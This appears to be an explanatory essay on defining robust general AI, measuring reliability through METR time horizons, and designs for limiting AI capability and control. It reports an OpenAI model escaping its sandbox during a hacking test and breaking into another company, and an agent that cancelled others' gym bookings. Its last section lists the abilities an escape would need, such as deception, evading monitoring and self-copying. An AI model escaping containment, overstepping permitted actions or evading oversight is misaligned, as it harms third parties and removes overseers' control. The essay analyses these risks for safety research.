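A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Both questions also require a single unified system that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects it sees in a game. A bundle of four separate programs, one for each test, would not qualify.

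The stronger question is harder, but it is only partly a test of robustness. It requires at least 75 per cent in every subject, so good results in some subjects can't make up for failure in others, and it counts only the first answer to each programming problem, which favours dependable systems. But one successful demonstration is enough for the conversation and the model car, so a robot that failed with nine kits and assembled the tenth would qualify. The weaker question does require a system to pass its Turing test reliably, and its Atari game is the only explicit test of learning in either list. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* similarly objects that a rigid model that cannot give itself new capabilities might satisfy the stronger question.

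Current systems have most of the abilities in the weaker list. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that models had passed three of the four tests. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the mathematics, which left only the Atari game. The mathematics is the clearest case, since frontier models now solve problems far harder than those in any school exam. The claim about GPT-3 is doubtful, because OpenAI reported that it scored only about 78 per cent on Winogrande, one of the versions of the Winograd test that the question accepts. Later models are much stronger. The Atari game may not be very hard for current models either. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* mentions that Astra completed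 *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, by itself in 24 hours.

But Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026, and its wording largely explains why. A single system has to meet all four criteria, and either someone has to demonstrate this or the developer has to claim it credibly. A developer can hardly show that a model saw fewer than ten SAT exams when its training data includes a large part of the web. The site's administrators have interpreted the Turing test as an adversarial one with reasonably well-informed judges. Such a judge could expose a chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids, though the chatbot's refusal wouldn't show that it lacked ability. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

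The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later while AI has improved. Anthony's Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median date of 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 17 October 2027 by the end of October 2025, and 23 August 2028 in Metaculus's list of AGI questions for 26 July 2026. Some of this drift would have happened even if forecasters had learned nothing about AI. In August 2025 they put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, and when that date passed without a resolution, that probability had to move to later dates.

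The forecast date for the stronger question has been steadier. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 in August 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. The median was June 2033 that October, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026, and October 2032 in the July list. Forecasters put the two milestones about four years apart. That interval is a forecast about eight particular tests and may differ a good deal from the time needed to make a broad system dependable.

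### Grades, phases and Marcus's robust AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, proposes grades instead of tests. His table of grades appears in "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*.

| Aguirre's grade | Definition | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI, or human-competitive AI | Performs a broad range of tasks at the average human level and sometimes above it | o1, Claude 3.5 |
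| Partial AGI, or expert-competitive AI | Performs most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Full AGI | Autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learns efficiently and transfers what it knows | None |

Aguirre compares weak AGI to a smart but limited temporary worker. Partial AGI would do reliable technical work with only an occasional silly mistake, and full AGI could run a company without help or oversight. He points out that no single person meets the standard for full AGI, which is closer to what a large group of top experts could do together. His table also gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, so "weak" has two meanings in the same table.

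These grades combine skill, independence and learning, but a system can improve in one without improving in the others. A machine could be as dependable and independent as a conscientious office worker of average ability without being an expert at anything, and Aguirre's table has no obvious place for such a machine.

*Four Phases of AGI*, written for people who work on policy, defines AGI broadly enough to include advanced chatbots and divides it into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI. Below-human systems do many things but "don't seem to quite work yet". They cannot finish long tasks by themselves, and hostile users can easily make them fail. The human-level phase begins when systems start to work for a wide range of the valuable tasks people do, though not necessarily all of them. The boundary between weak and robust general AI falls at the start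 of this phase, well before superhuman skill. The two later phases are defined by how powerful the systems are. Moderately superhuman systems do things no human could, and superintelligent ones could defeat humanity in a conflict.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined robust AI as intelligence that people can count on to apply its knowledge systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems. It should also combine knowledge from different sources and carry what it learns in one context over to another, as an ordinary adult would be expected to do. It need not be superhuman or able to improve itself.

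Marcus's definition centres on dependability and transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Aguirre's full AGI also requires continued learning and long unaided work. A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a model might solve a new kind of puzzle but have no memory of it the next day, or work for a week on a familiar kind of job but be useless on an unfamiliar one. The term "robust general AI" is most useful for systems that have all four properties across most of their range of tasks.

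### How small errors add up

Dependability matters most in long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the whole task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
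|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional nine in a system's per-step reliability lets it take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it turns a system that usually fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds.

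The calculation understates the reliability of systems that can correct themselves. If a system makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes in time, its effective success rate is 99.9 per cent per step. Robustness therefore includes the ability to recover, and current systems are inconsistent at this. Tom's Hardware describes a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which GPT-6 Astra got further in the game *Minecraft* than any previous AI system. Then an explosion destroyed the chest that held its best equipment and the bed that marked its restarting point, and the model spent the next several hours almost entirely on farming potatoes.

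### METR's two time horizons

METR has measured how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. The human working time at that point is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the human working time where the same curve crosses 80 per cent. The horizon measures difficulty, so it need not match the time the model itself spends on a task.

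*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 50 per cent horizon was just under five hours, but METR put its 80 per cent horizon at only 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR's figures for earlier models. The first three rows below use METR's older set of tasks, and the last uses a revised set. METR's 80 per cent figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's spring 2026 model, was about three hours, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four.

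| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 3 to 4 h | At least 4 |

Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon tripled while the 80 per cent horizon grew by seven minutes. For most of 2025, models learned to do some much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80 per cent horizon then rose about sevenfold with Mythos, so the gap doesn't always widen.

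If a model made errors at a constant rate throughout a task, as in the calculation above, its 50 per cent horizon would be 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon (log 0.5 divided by log 0.8), whatever the error rate. The measured ratios are all larger. One likely explanation is that length is only part of what makes a task hard, and that models fail some short tasks for other reasons. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, gives it about an 88 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task and still a 43 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

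Two quite different systems can also have the same 50 per cent success rate on five-hour tasks. One might nearly always succeed at half of the tasks and nearly always fail at the rest, while the other has an even chance on each. The first is far more useful to anyone who can tell in advance which tasks it is likely to complete.

The exact numbers are very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and he quotes Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it was difficult to set an upper limit. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks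 it then had.

The human times are a further source of error. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so METR's figures are much better evidence of the rate of progress than of how long a task a given model can do.

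In November 2026, METR published a new set of measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

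### From test tasks to real work

Critics have doubted from the start that METR's tasks represent ordinary jobs. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care taken in collecting the tasks but objected to measuring difficulty by human working time and to using a 50 per cent success rate as the standard. Witkin repeats METR's own list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes severely. All of these differences probably make the tasks easier than real jobs.

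Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, and these are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours, compared with about a week for METR's tasks. Naam calculates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure already allows for some failures the model didn't cause, such as those due to ambiguous instructions and broken tools.

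Some of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would list at five hours could therefore take a company's own specialist half an hour. Naam acknowledges this but finds gaps of 33 and 41 times when he compares the company figures with estimates based on METR's data. The messiness of real work probably accounts for much of the rest. He also argues that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. Even so, success rates at OpenAI have improved quickly since March, when they were 23 per cent on the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 per cent on the longer ones.

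### Where frontier models are robust

The same system can look robust in one kind of work and weak in another. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those involving launching one, and 25 per cent of those involving writing the code that runs finished models. No single figure would describe their dependability well, even across these three technical jobs in one company.

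Competing models also have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

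The difference is larger between work that a program can check and work that depends on judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so use reinforcement learning on a large scale. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are a small sample, but the results match what some users report. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the version of Astra released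 in November 2026 could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted.

Transfer to unfamiliar tasks has improved more than many critics expected. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, wrote them down as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as calling Astra a genuine advance by several accounts. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that an OpenAI product now builds them.

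Continued learning is further behind. Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends, so working out a new method afterwards doesn't change them. The model can save notes and reread them, which is enough for many jobs, but notes are a poor substitute for practice, as they would be for a surgeon. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues because it lacked this kind of learning.

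These differences help explain why informed people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's reply that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions. Forrester thinks Marcus's own standard is too demanding, because several of the ten requirements for AGI he set out in a bet seem closer to superintelligence. If AGI means a broad system with expert skill in many fields, Brockman has a good case. Present models still fall well short of the robust AI Marcus described in 2020, because they misunderstand plain requests more often than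 an ordinary adult with Astra's mathematical ability would.

### A threshold or a slope

People who see a threshold between weak and robust general AI think that something specific is missing and that more of the same progress won't supply it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats continued learning, generalisation and reliability as unsolved research problems. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared language models to his Tesla, which appears to do everything a driver does but is still far from reliable. On this view, scores on familiar tasks can rise for years without producing a robust system, and it is hard to predict from any chart when the breakthrough will come.

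The case for a gradual transition rests on measurements of the properties themselves. METR's time horizons have grown at both the 50 and the 80 per cent success standard, and OpenAI's agents have improved month by month on real research tasks. *Four Phases of AGI* describes its phases as blurry bands of varying width, and notes that a system mostly in one band may have some abilities that belong in another. It gives 2025 as a possible end for the below-human phase and 2028 for the human-level phase. The evidence from late 2026 fits a system partway across that boundary, and past it in mathematics and much of programming.

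Dependability and the ability to work unaided for long periods are better described as improving gradually, but gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. If a system's error rate per step halves four times, from 4 per cent to 0.25 per cent, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 2 per cent to 13, 37, 61 and then 78 per cent. An employer would notice little change after the first halving but a large improvement by the third.

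Supervision adds another jump. A system that gets 80 per cent of its work right saves almost no time when checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, because someone has to check all of it to find the errors. The system saves much more time once errors are rare or minor enough for people to stop checking. That point differs by job, and a company might reach it for monitoring training runs years before it does for choosing what to research.

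Continued learning is the best candidate for a real threshold between weakly general and robust general AI. More reliable note-taking may close the gap gradually, in which case the slope view would be right here too. If it doesn't, a model could handle longer and longer tasks and still start each new job with the same skills it had when its training ended.

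## What it can mean to limit an AI system's capability

A developer who wanted to stop short of robust general AI could limit a system in several ways. The system could know about fewer subjects, be less good at them, ask permission more often, or offer some of its abilities only to some people. Writers use "limited" and "bounded" for all of these, but the limits prevent different kinds of harm. The table separates six kinds of limit and applies each to a hypothetical AI system that helps run a hospital pharmacy.

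| Limit on | What the developer restricts | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The subjects or tasks the system can handle | It can deal with medicines but can't write software |
| Skill level | How well it handles them | It checks prescriptions about as well as a newly qualified pharmacist |
| Autonomy | How much it does without human direction or approval | It drafts each order and waits for a pharmacist to approve it |
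| Permitted actions | What it can affect, and how | It can read patient records but can't change them |
| Optimisation effort | How hard it searches for a better result | Asked to cut waste, it stops at the first plan that saves 10 per cent |
| User access | Who may use which of its abilities | Any nurse can ask about side effects, but only pharmacists can ask about lethal doses |

A system can have any of these limits without the others. If the pharmacy system could only reorder paracetamol, but could do so all night with nobody watching, its actions would be tightly limited and its autonomy would not. The worst it could do is order far too much paracetamol. A system that could do anything in the building, but only after a pharmacist approved each step, would have limited autonomy but no limit on its actions, and it could do any harm that a tired pharmacist failed to notice.

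The limit on optimisation effort is probably the least familiar. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. A limit on permitted actions would have prevented this if somebody had thought to forbid it, but a limit on optimisation might have prevented it without anyone foreseeing the trick. An agent making only an ordinary effort would have reported that the class was full. One proposed family of decision rules limits optimisation by having the agent choose at random among reasonably good plans instead of taking the best one.

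Limits on domain and on access can also look the same from outside. A nurse who asks about lethal doses gets no answer from a model that never learned them, or from one that learned them but withholds them. Someone who steals the model or tricks it into answering can extract the doses only if the model learned them.

The limits also differ in how people can check them. An engineer can list the databases a system may change and test that the software enforces the list, but there is no such list of what a language model can do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. A claim such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack" therefore needs a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably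 safe for a particular use.

Such an argument can go out of date if a supplier updates a model without telling the companies that built products on it, or if somebody makes the same model far more capable by putting it into a better harness, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A simpler and more widely used picture has three properties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and argues that the most acute risks come from systems that have all three. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries adopted the same picture in a statement of AI safety research priorities that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The first three examples below come from that statement and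 the others from Aguirre.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| A robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |
| A small language model | Low | High | Low |
| A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| A highly capable system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
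| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The Singapore statement describes AlphaFold and the lawn mower as easy to control. It rates the car's risk of loss of control as negligible because the car's generality is low. A car can still kill people, so the picture is a guide to the risk of losing control and is little help in judging the risk of accidents. Aguirre expects systems with two of the properties to be more useful than systems with one, but also riskier and harder to manage. He would make legal liability depend on the three properties. The developer of a system with all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if no one could prove fault, while the developer of a system that lacked one of them could claim ordinary fault-based liability.

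Generality corresponds to the limit on domain, and intelligence to the limit on skill. Autonomy covers two of the six limits, which can cause confusion. The Singapore statement's main method for limiting autonomy is sandboxing, or running an agent in a closed-off environment that restricts how it can affect the world. Sandboxing limits the agent's permitted actions, but the agent may still work for days without asking anyone for approval. Raghavan and Schneier recount that in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test got out of its isolated environment and broke into another company. The sandbox was apparently being used to enforce both limits, and when it failed, no requirement for human approval was in place.

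The picture leaves out optimisation effort and user access. Aguirre seems to recognise the omission of access, since he says in a footnote that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system has only one of the three properties, and the danger comes from who might use it.

Developers may also be unable to adjust the properties separately. Aguirre concedes that pushing one of them very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar problem within generality. In *Limited AGI*, he observes that a general AI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders can't simply set the two at different levels. *A Case for the Least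 Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Yudkowsky and others the stronger view that nobody can securely weaken an AGI in one domain without ruining it altogether.

The stronger view fits poorly with existing systems. GPT-5's uneven scores show that a broad system can be excellent in one area and very weak in another. But OpenAI didn't choose those gaps, so they don't show that a developer can decide where the gaps will be. Whether a developer can do so may also depend on what it wants to leave out. A system could work out a good deal of chemistry from physics, but it could hardly deduce the results of a particular laboratory's experiments.

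### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Many designs proposed as limited AI come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for an online reading group, describes three of his types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-term goals. An AI office worker that managed its own work would count as a sovereign.

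None of these types limits skill. An oracle is limited in its permitted actions. Its designers can also limit its domain by letting it answer only questions about mathematics, or restrict its actions further by allowing only a yes, a no or a probability. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. A genie's autonomy is limited only between commands, when it has to wait for the next one. A genie commanded to keep a country prosperous may not need another command for decades, which makes it very similar to a sovereign.

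Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle could answer a question about how to build a sovereign, and a sovereign could limit itself to answering questions. He therefore regarded them as different approaches to control, not different levels of ability. He also did not think it was obvious which was safest, since even an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

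A genie might also describe its plan before acting, so its user could object. According to *Superintelligence 15*, this probably wouldn't help in the cases that matter most. A description of a large plan has to leave out nearly all the details, and a genie that misunderstands what its user cares about won't know which ones to mention. The preview is useful mainly when the genie already suspects something might be unwelcome.

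Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs goals even if it only answers questions, because finding a hard answer involves deciding what to learn and which lines of thought to pursue, and a system needs goals to make those decisions. Language models have weakened this argument, because they learned to answer many questions just by predicting text. The argument still partly applies to models that developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length, since these choose what to look up and when to abandon an approach. Even so, a goal of finding an answer is much narrower than a goal about the state of the world.

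### Limited tasks and tools

Yudkowsky's own proposal was a task-directed AGI, which he describes as a version of Bostrom's genie. It would carry out short-term goals that its users give it. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AGI that could paint all cars pink without converting everything it could ever reach into pink cars. Such an AGI would do a reasonable job and stop. An agent that tried to make it as certain as possible that every car is pink would never finish, because it could always add another coat, look for cars it had missed, or guard against people who might repaint them.

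The central limit in this design is therefore on optimisation effort, although Yudkowsky adds others. A penalty on large side effects would make the system avoid large-scale plans. A restriction he calls behaviourism would stop it from modelling human minds in more detail than its designers had approved. This limits the system's domain and would presumably make it worse at manipulating people. Yudkowsky would rather the system not run a dangerous search than run one and rely on it to return a safe answer. The main obstacle is that more computing power and resources help with almost any task, so the designers would have to stop the system from seeking them in a great many places.

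"Tool AI" is harder to classify because people define it differently. Bostrom uses the term for a system that is not designed to pursue goals. Such a system might run unattended. *Superintelligence 15* describes a hypothetical one that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into engaging books, without trying to do so more efficiently or to bring about any particular result. It would have considerable autonomy but do almost no optimisation of its own.

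Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" more broadly. His table in *Keep the Future Human* defines it as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about the average human level, and guaranteed control. He requires people to make the important decisions. Where the system acts without them, its developers have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, much as engineers publish the mean time between failures for a machine. A developer might meet this standard of control by limiting the system's domain, skill or autonomy. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply the guarantees. At present, proof works for short programs and simple properties, and nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a frontier model this way.

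### Many services, or one emulated person

Comprehensive AI services, the engineer Eric Drexler's alternative to a single AGI, limits the domain of each service but not of the collection as a whole. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines a growing collection of AI services that each perform a task for people. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do nearly everything at a superintelligent level without any single agent doing it all. His example of a safe service is a translation service, which could become far better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate.

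Drexler argues that such a service's task can stay narrow while its knowledge is broad, so he doesn't want to limit how much it knows. A translator, for example, produces better translations if it understands the world. He also thinks strong optimisation can help limit a system's abilities, contrary to the usual suspicion of it. If developers optimise a system hard to do one bounded task quickly and with few resources, it has little room left for abilities that the task doesn't require. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's worry, which is about how hard the finished system optimises the world, not how hard developers optimise the system.

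Cognitive emulation, which the London company Conjecture proposed in 2023, relies most heavily on limiting skill. Conjecture wanted to replace large models whose methods nobody can follow with systems that reason in steps a person could take and check. Such a system would have roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways, so its builders could predict what it couldn't do. It is hard to ensure that the system really reasons like a person. Language models trained on human writing can produce human-looking steps, but those steps don't always match how the model reached its answer.

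### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed recent design, a Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would understand the world without trying to change it, and they compare it to an idealised scientist who explains what happens and takes no action. The design does not limit which domains the system could work in or how skilled it could be.

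It has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and works out how probable each of them is. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. In the standard Bayesian form of this calculation,

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over the theories.

Suppose an agent proposes a change to the software that runs a factory, and somebody asks the Scientist AI how likely the change is to cause an accident. One theory of how the factory works is 90 per cent probable and implies a risk of 0.1 per cent. Another is 10 per cent probable and implies a risk of 20 per cent. The answer is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. A system that used only the most probable theory would have answered 0.1 per cent, and operators who accept risks of up to 1 per cent would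 have made the change.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep a Scientist AI from having goals. They would reward it in training for explaining data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the effects of its actions. A model that imitates people learns from a salesman's letter to write sales letters, while a Scientist AI should learn that the writer wants to sell something. They would also fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world, so that the system could not improve its score by influencing events.

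A prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. A trusted forecast that a candidate will lose might persuade her supporters to stay at home. A system that gained from being right would have a reason to publish forecasts that change the result. To avoid this, the operators could ask the Scientist AI what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything.

The training objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, which should rule out solutions with hidden aims. More computing power would bring the system closer to them, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows, unlike current systems. This is the most uncertain claim in the paper, which is a research plan. Any real system will only approximate the best solution, and one that is nearly right on average could still be badly wrong on the rare questions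 where a mistake would be catastrophic.

Bengio and colleagues list several limits for developers who build agents anyway: narrow knowledge, a small range of actions, a short planning horizon, and a second AI that checks each action. The first two limit the agent's domain and permitted actions. A short planning horizon restricts optimisation, because the agent can't look for plans that take months to produce results. The second AI restricts autonomy, although a machine rather than a person approves each action.

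The next table compares the designs. "Yes" means the limit is part of the design, and "optional" means a builder could add it without changing the basic idea. Several entries are judgements about proposals that leave the point open.

| Design | Domain | Skill | Autonomy | Permitted actions | Optimisation | User access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Optional | No | Yes | Yes, answers only | Optional | Optional |
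| Genie | Optional | No | Between commands | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Sovereign | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Task-directed AGI | Partly, on modelling people | Optional | Yes, between tasks | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Optional | Usually | Yes | Yes, where it acts alone | Optional | Optional |
| Comprehensive AI services | For each service | No | Partly | For each service | No | Optional |
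| Cognitive emulation | No | Yes, about human level | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Scientist AI | No | No | Yes | Yes, answers only | Yes, no goals in the world | Optional |

No design has "yes" under user access. All of them mainly address the danger that an AI system will act against people's intentions, so each would need a separate safeguard against a user with bad intentions. Few limit skill either. Most of their inventors wanted the benefits of very capable AI and tried to restrict what it does with its abilities.

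### Where the limits blur

An investment fund could ask an oracle every minute which trades to make and have a program place them automatically. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the fund would now have a system that trades by itself. The agents of 2026 work in much the same way. A model produces text, its harness carries out any commands in the text and returns the results, and the model produces more text. Limits on autonomy and actions, like limits on generality, make most sense when applied to the whole system, because the model alone may look like an oracle.

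Requiring a person to approve an AI system's recommendations limits its autonomy only if the person really decides whether to accept each one. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each of 500 recommendations finishes in under an hour and a half and probably stops very few, so the requirement hardly limits the system's autonomy in practice, however strict it is on paper.

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail is also an oracle whose answers take effect automatically, since its risk estimate determines whether an agent may act. In most settings, the danger is limited because the guardrail can only block actions. Blocking is fairly safe when the agent is writing a report, but much less safe when the agent is adjusting a patient's ventilator.

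Drexler argues that a system of many AI services is not equivalent to one agent pursuing one goal. This is true as long as the services work separately, but launching a product requires design, accounting, marketing and legal services to work together. If people divide up the job and judge the results, the system is limited in autonomy even though it has no limit on domain. If another AI service coordinates the work, the collection can behave like a general agent. Services that develop new services weaken the domain limit further, because the system can produce any ability it lacks. Drexler says that his model only mitigates the problem of controlling AGI, and that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

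Even if each copy of an AI system stays within a limit on its skill, many fast copies together could do far more than that limit suggests. An emulated person with ordinary abilities might be no more dangerous than a human employee. But a thousand copies, working at a hundred times human speed, would each do nearly two years of work every week. Aguirre asks whether a chief executive could stay in charge of a company in which everyone else worked that fast.

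The translator is a hard case for the domain limit because its task is narrow but its knowledge is broad. To translate virology papers well, it has to understand a lot of virology. It counts as limited if "domain" means what the system is for, but not if it means what the system knows. A narrow task may be enough to prevent a translation service from turning into an agent. But if a user can retrain the model or trick it into answering questions, the model is only really limited if it lacks the knowledge. A developer who wants that limit has to keep the knowledge out during training or remove it afterwards.

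## Whether narrower or weaker systems are safer

Keeping a subject out of a model's training makes the model less useful, so a developer needs to know how much safety this buys. The main argument for narrow AI concerns loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The argument runs as follows:

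1. To escape human control and stay free of it, a system must be competent in many domains.
2. A narrow system lacks most of that competence.
3. People can specify, test and verify the behaviour of a narrow system more easily than that of a general one.
4. Narrow systems therefore carry less risk of loss of control.

Some AI systems already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess or detecting cancer in scans. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape.

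### The abilities an escape would take

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system with goals hostile to people would have to plan carefully, acquire resources and skills, gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally take away humanity's power to resist. It would also have to hide its intentions from anyone who could switch it off. AlphaFold has none of the relevant abilities listed in the *International AI Safety Report*, which include deceiving people, inferring what they believe, recognising a test, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and making working copies of itself.

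Lacking a single ability could greatly reduce a system's chance of escaping. Suppose an escape takes five steps, each requiring a different ability, and a system has a 90 per cent chance of success at each. It would complete all five about 59 per cent of the time. If its developer cut its chance at the hacking step to 1 per cent, its overall chance would fall to about 0.7 per cent. But this works only if the system has no other way to complete that step. If it could persuade an employee to give it access instead, and this worked 80 per cent of the time, its overall chance would be about 53 per cent.

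*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which abilities a system would need to escape human control, what smaller abilities make them up, or how much of each would be enough. Escape plausibly takes broad competence, but developers still don't know how narrow a system has to be to prevent it.

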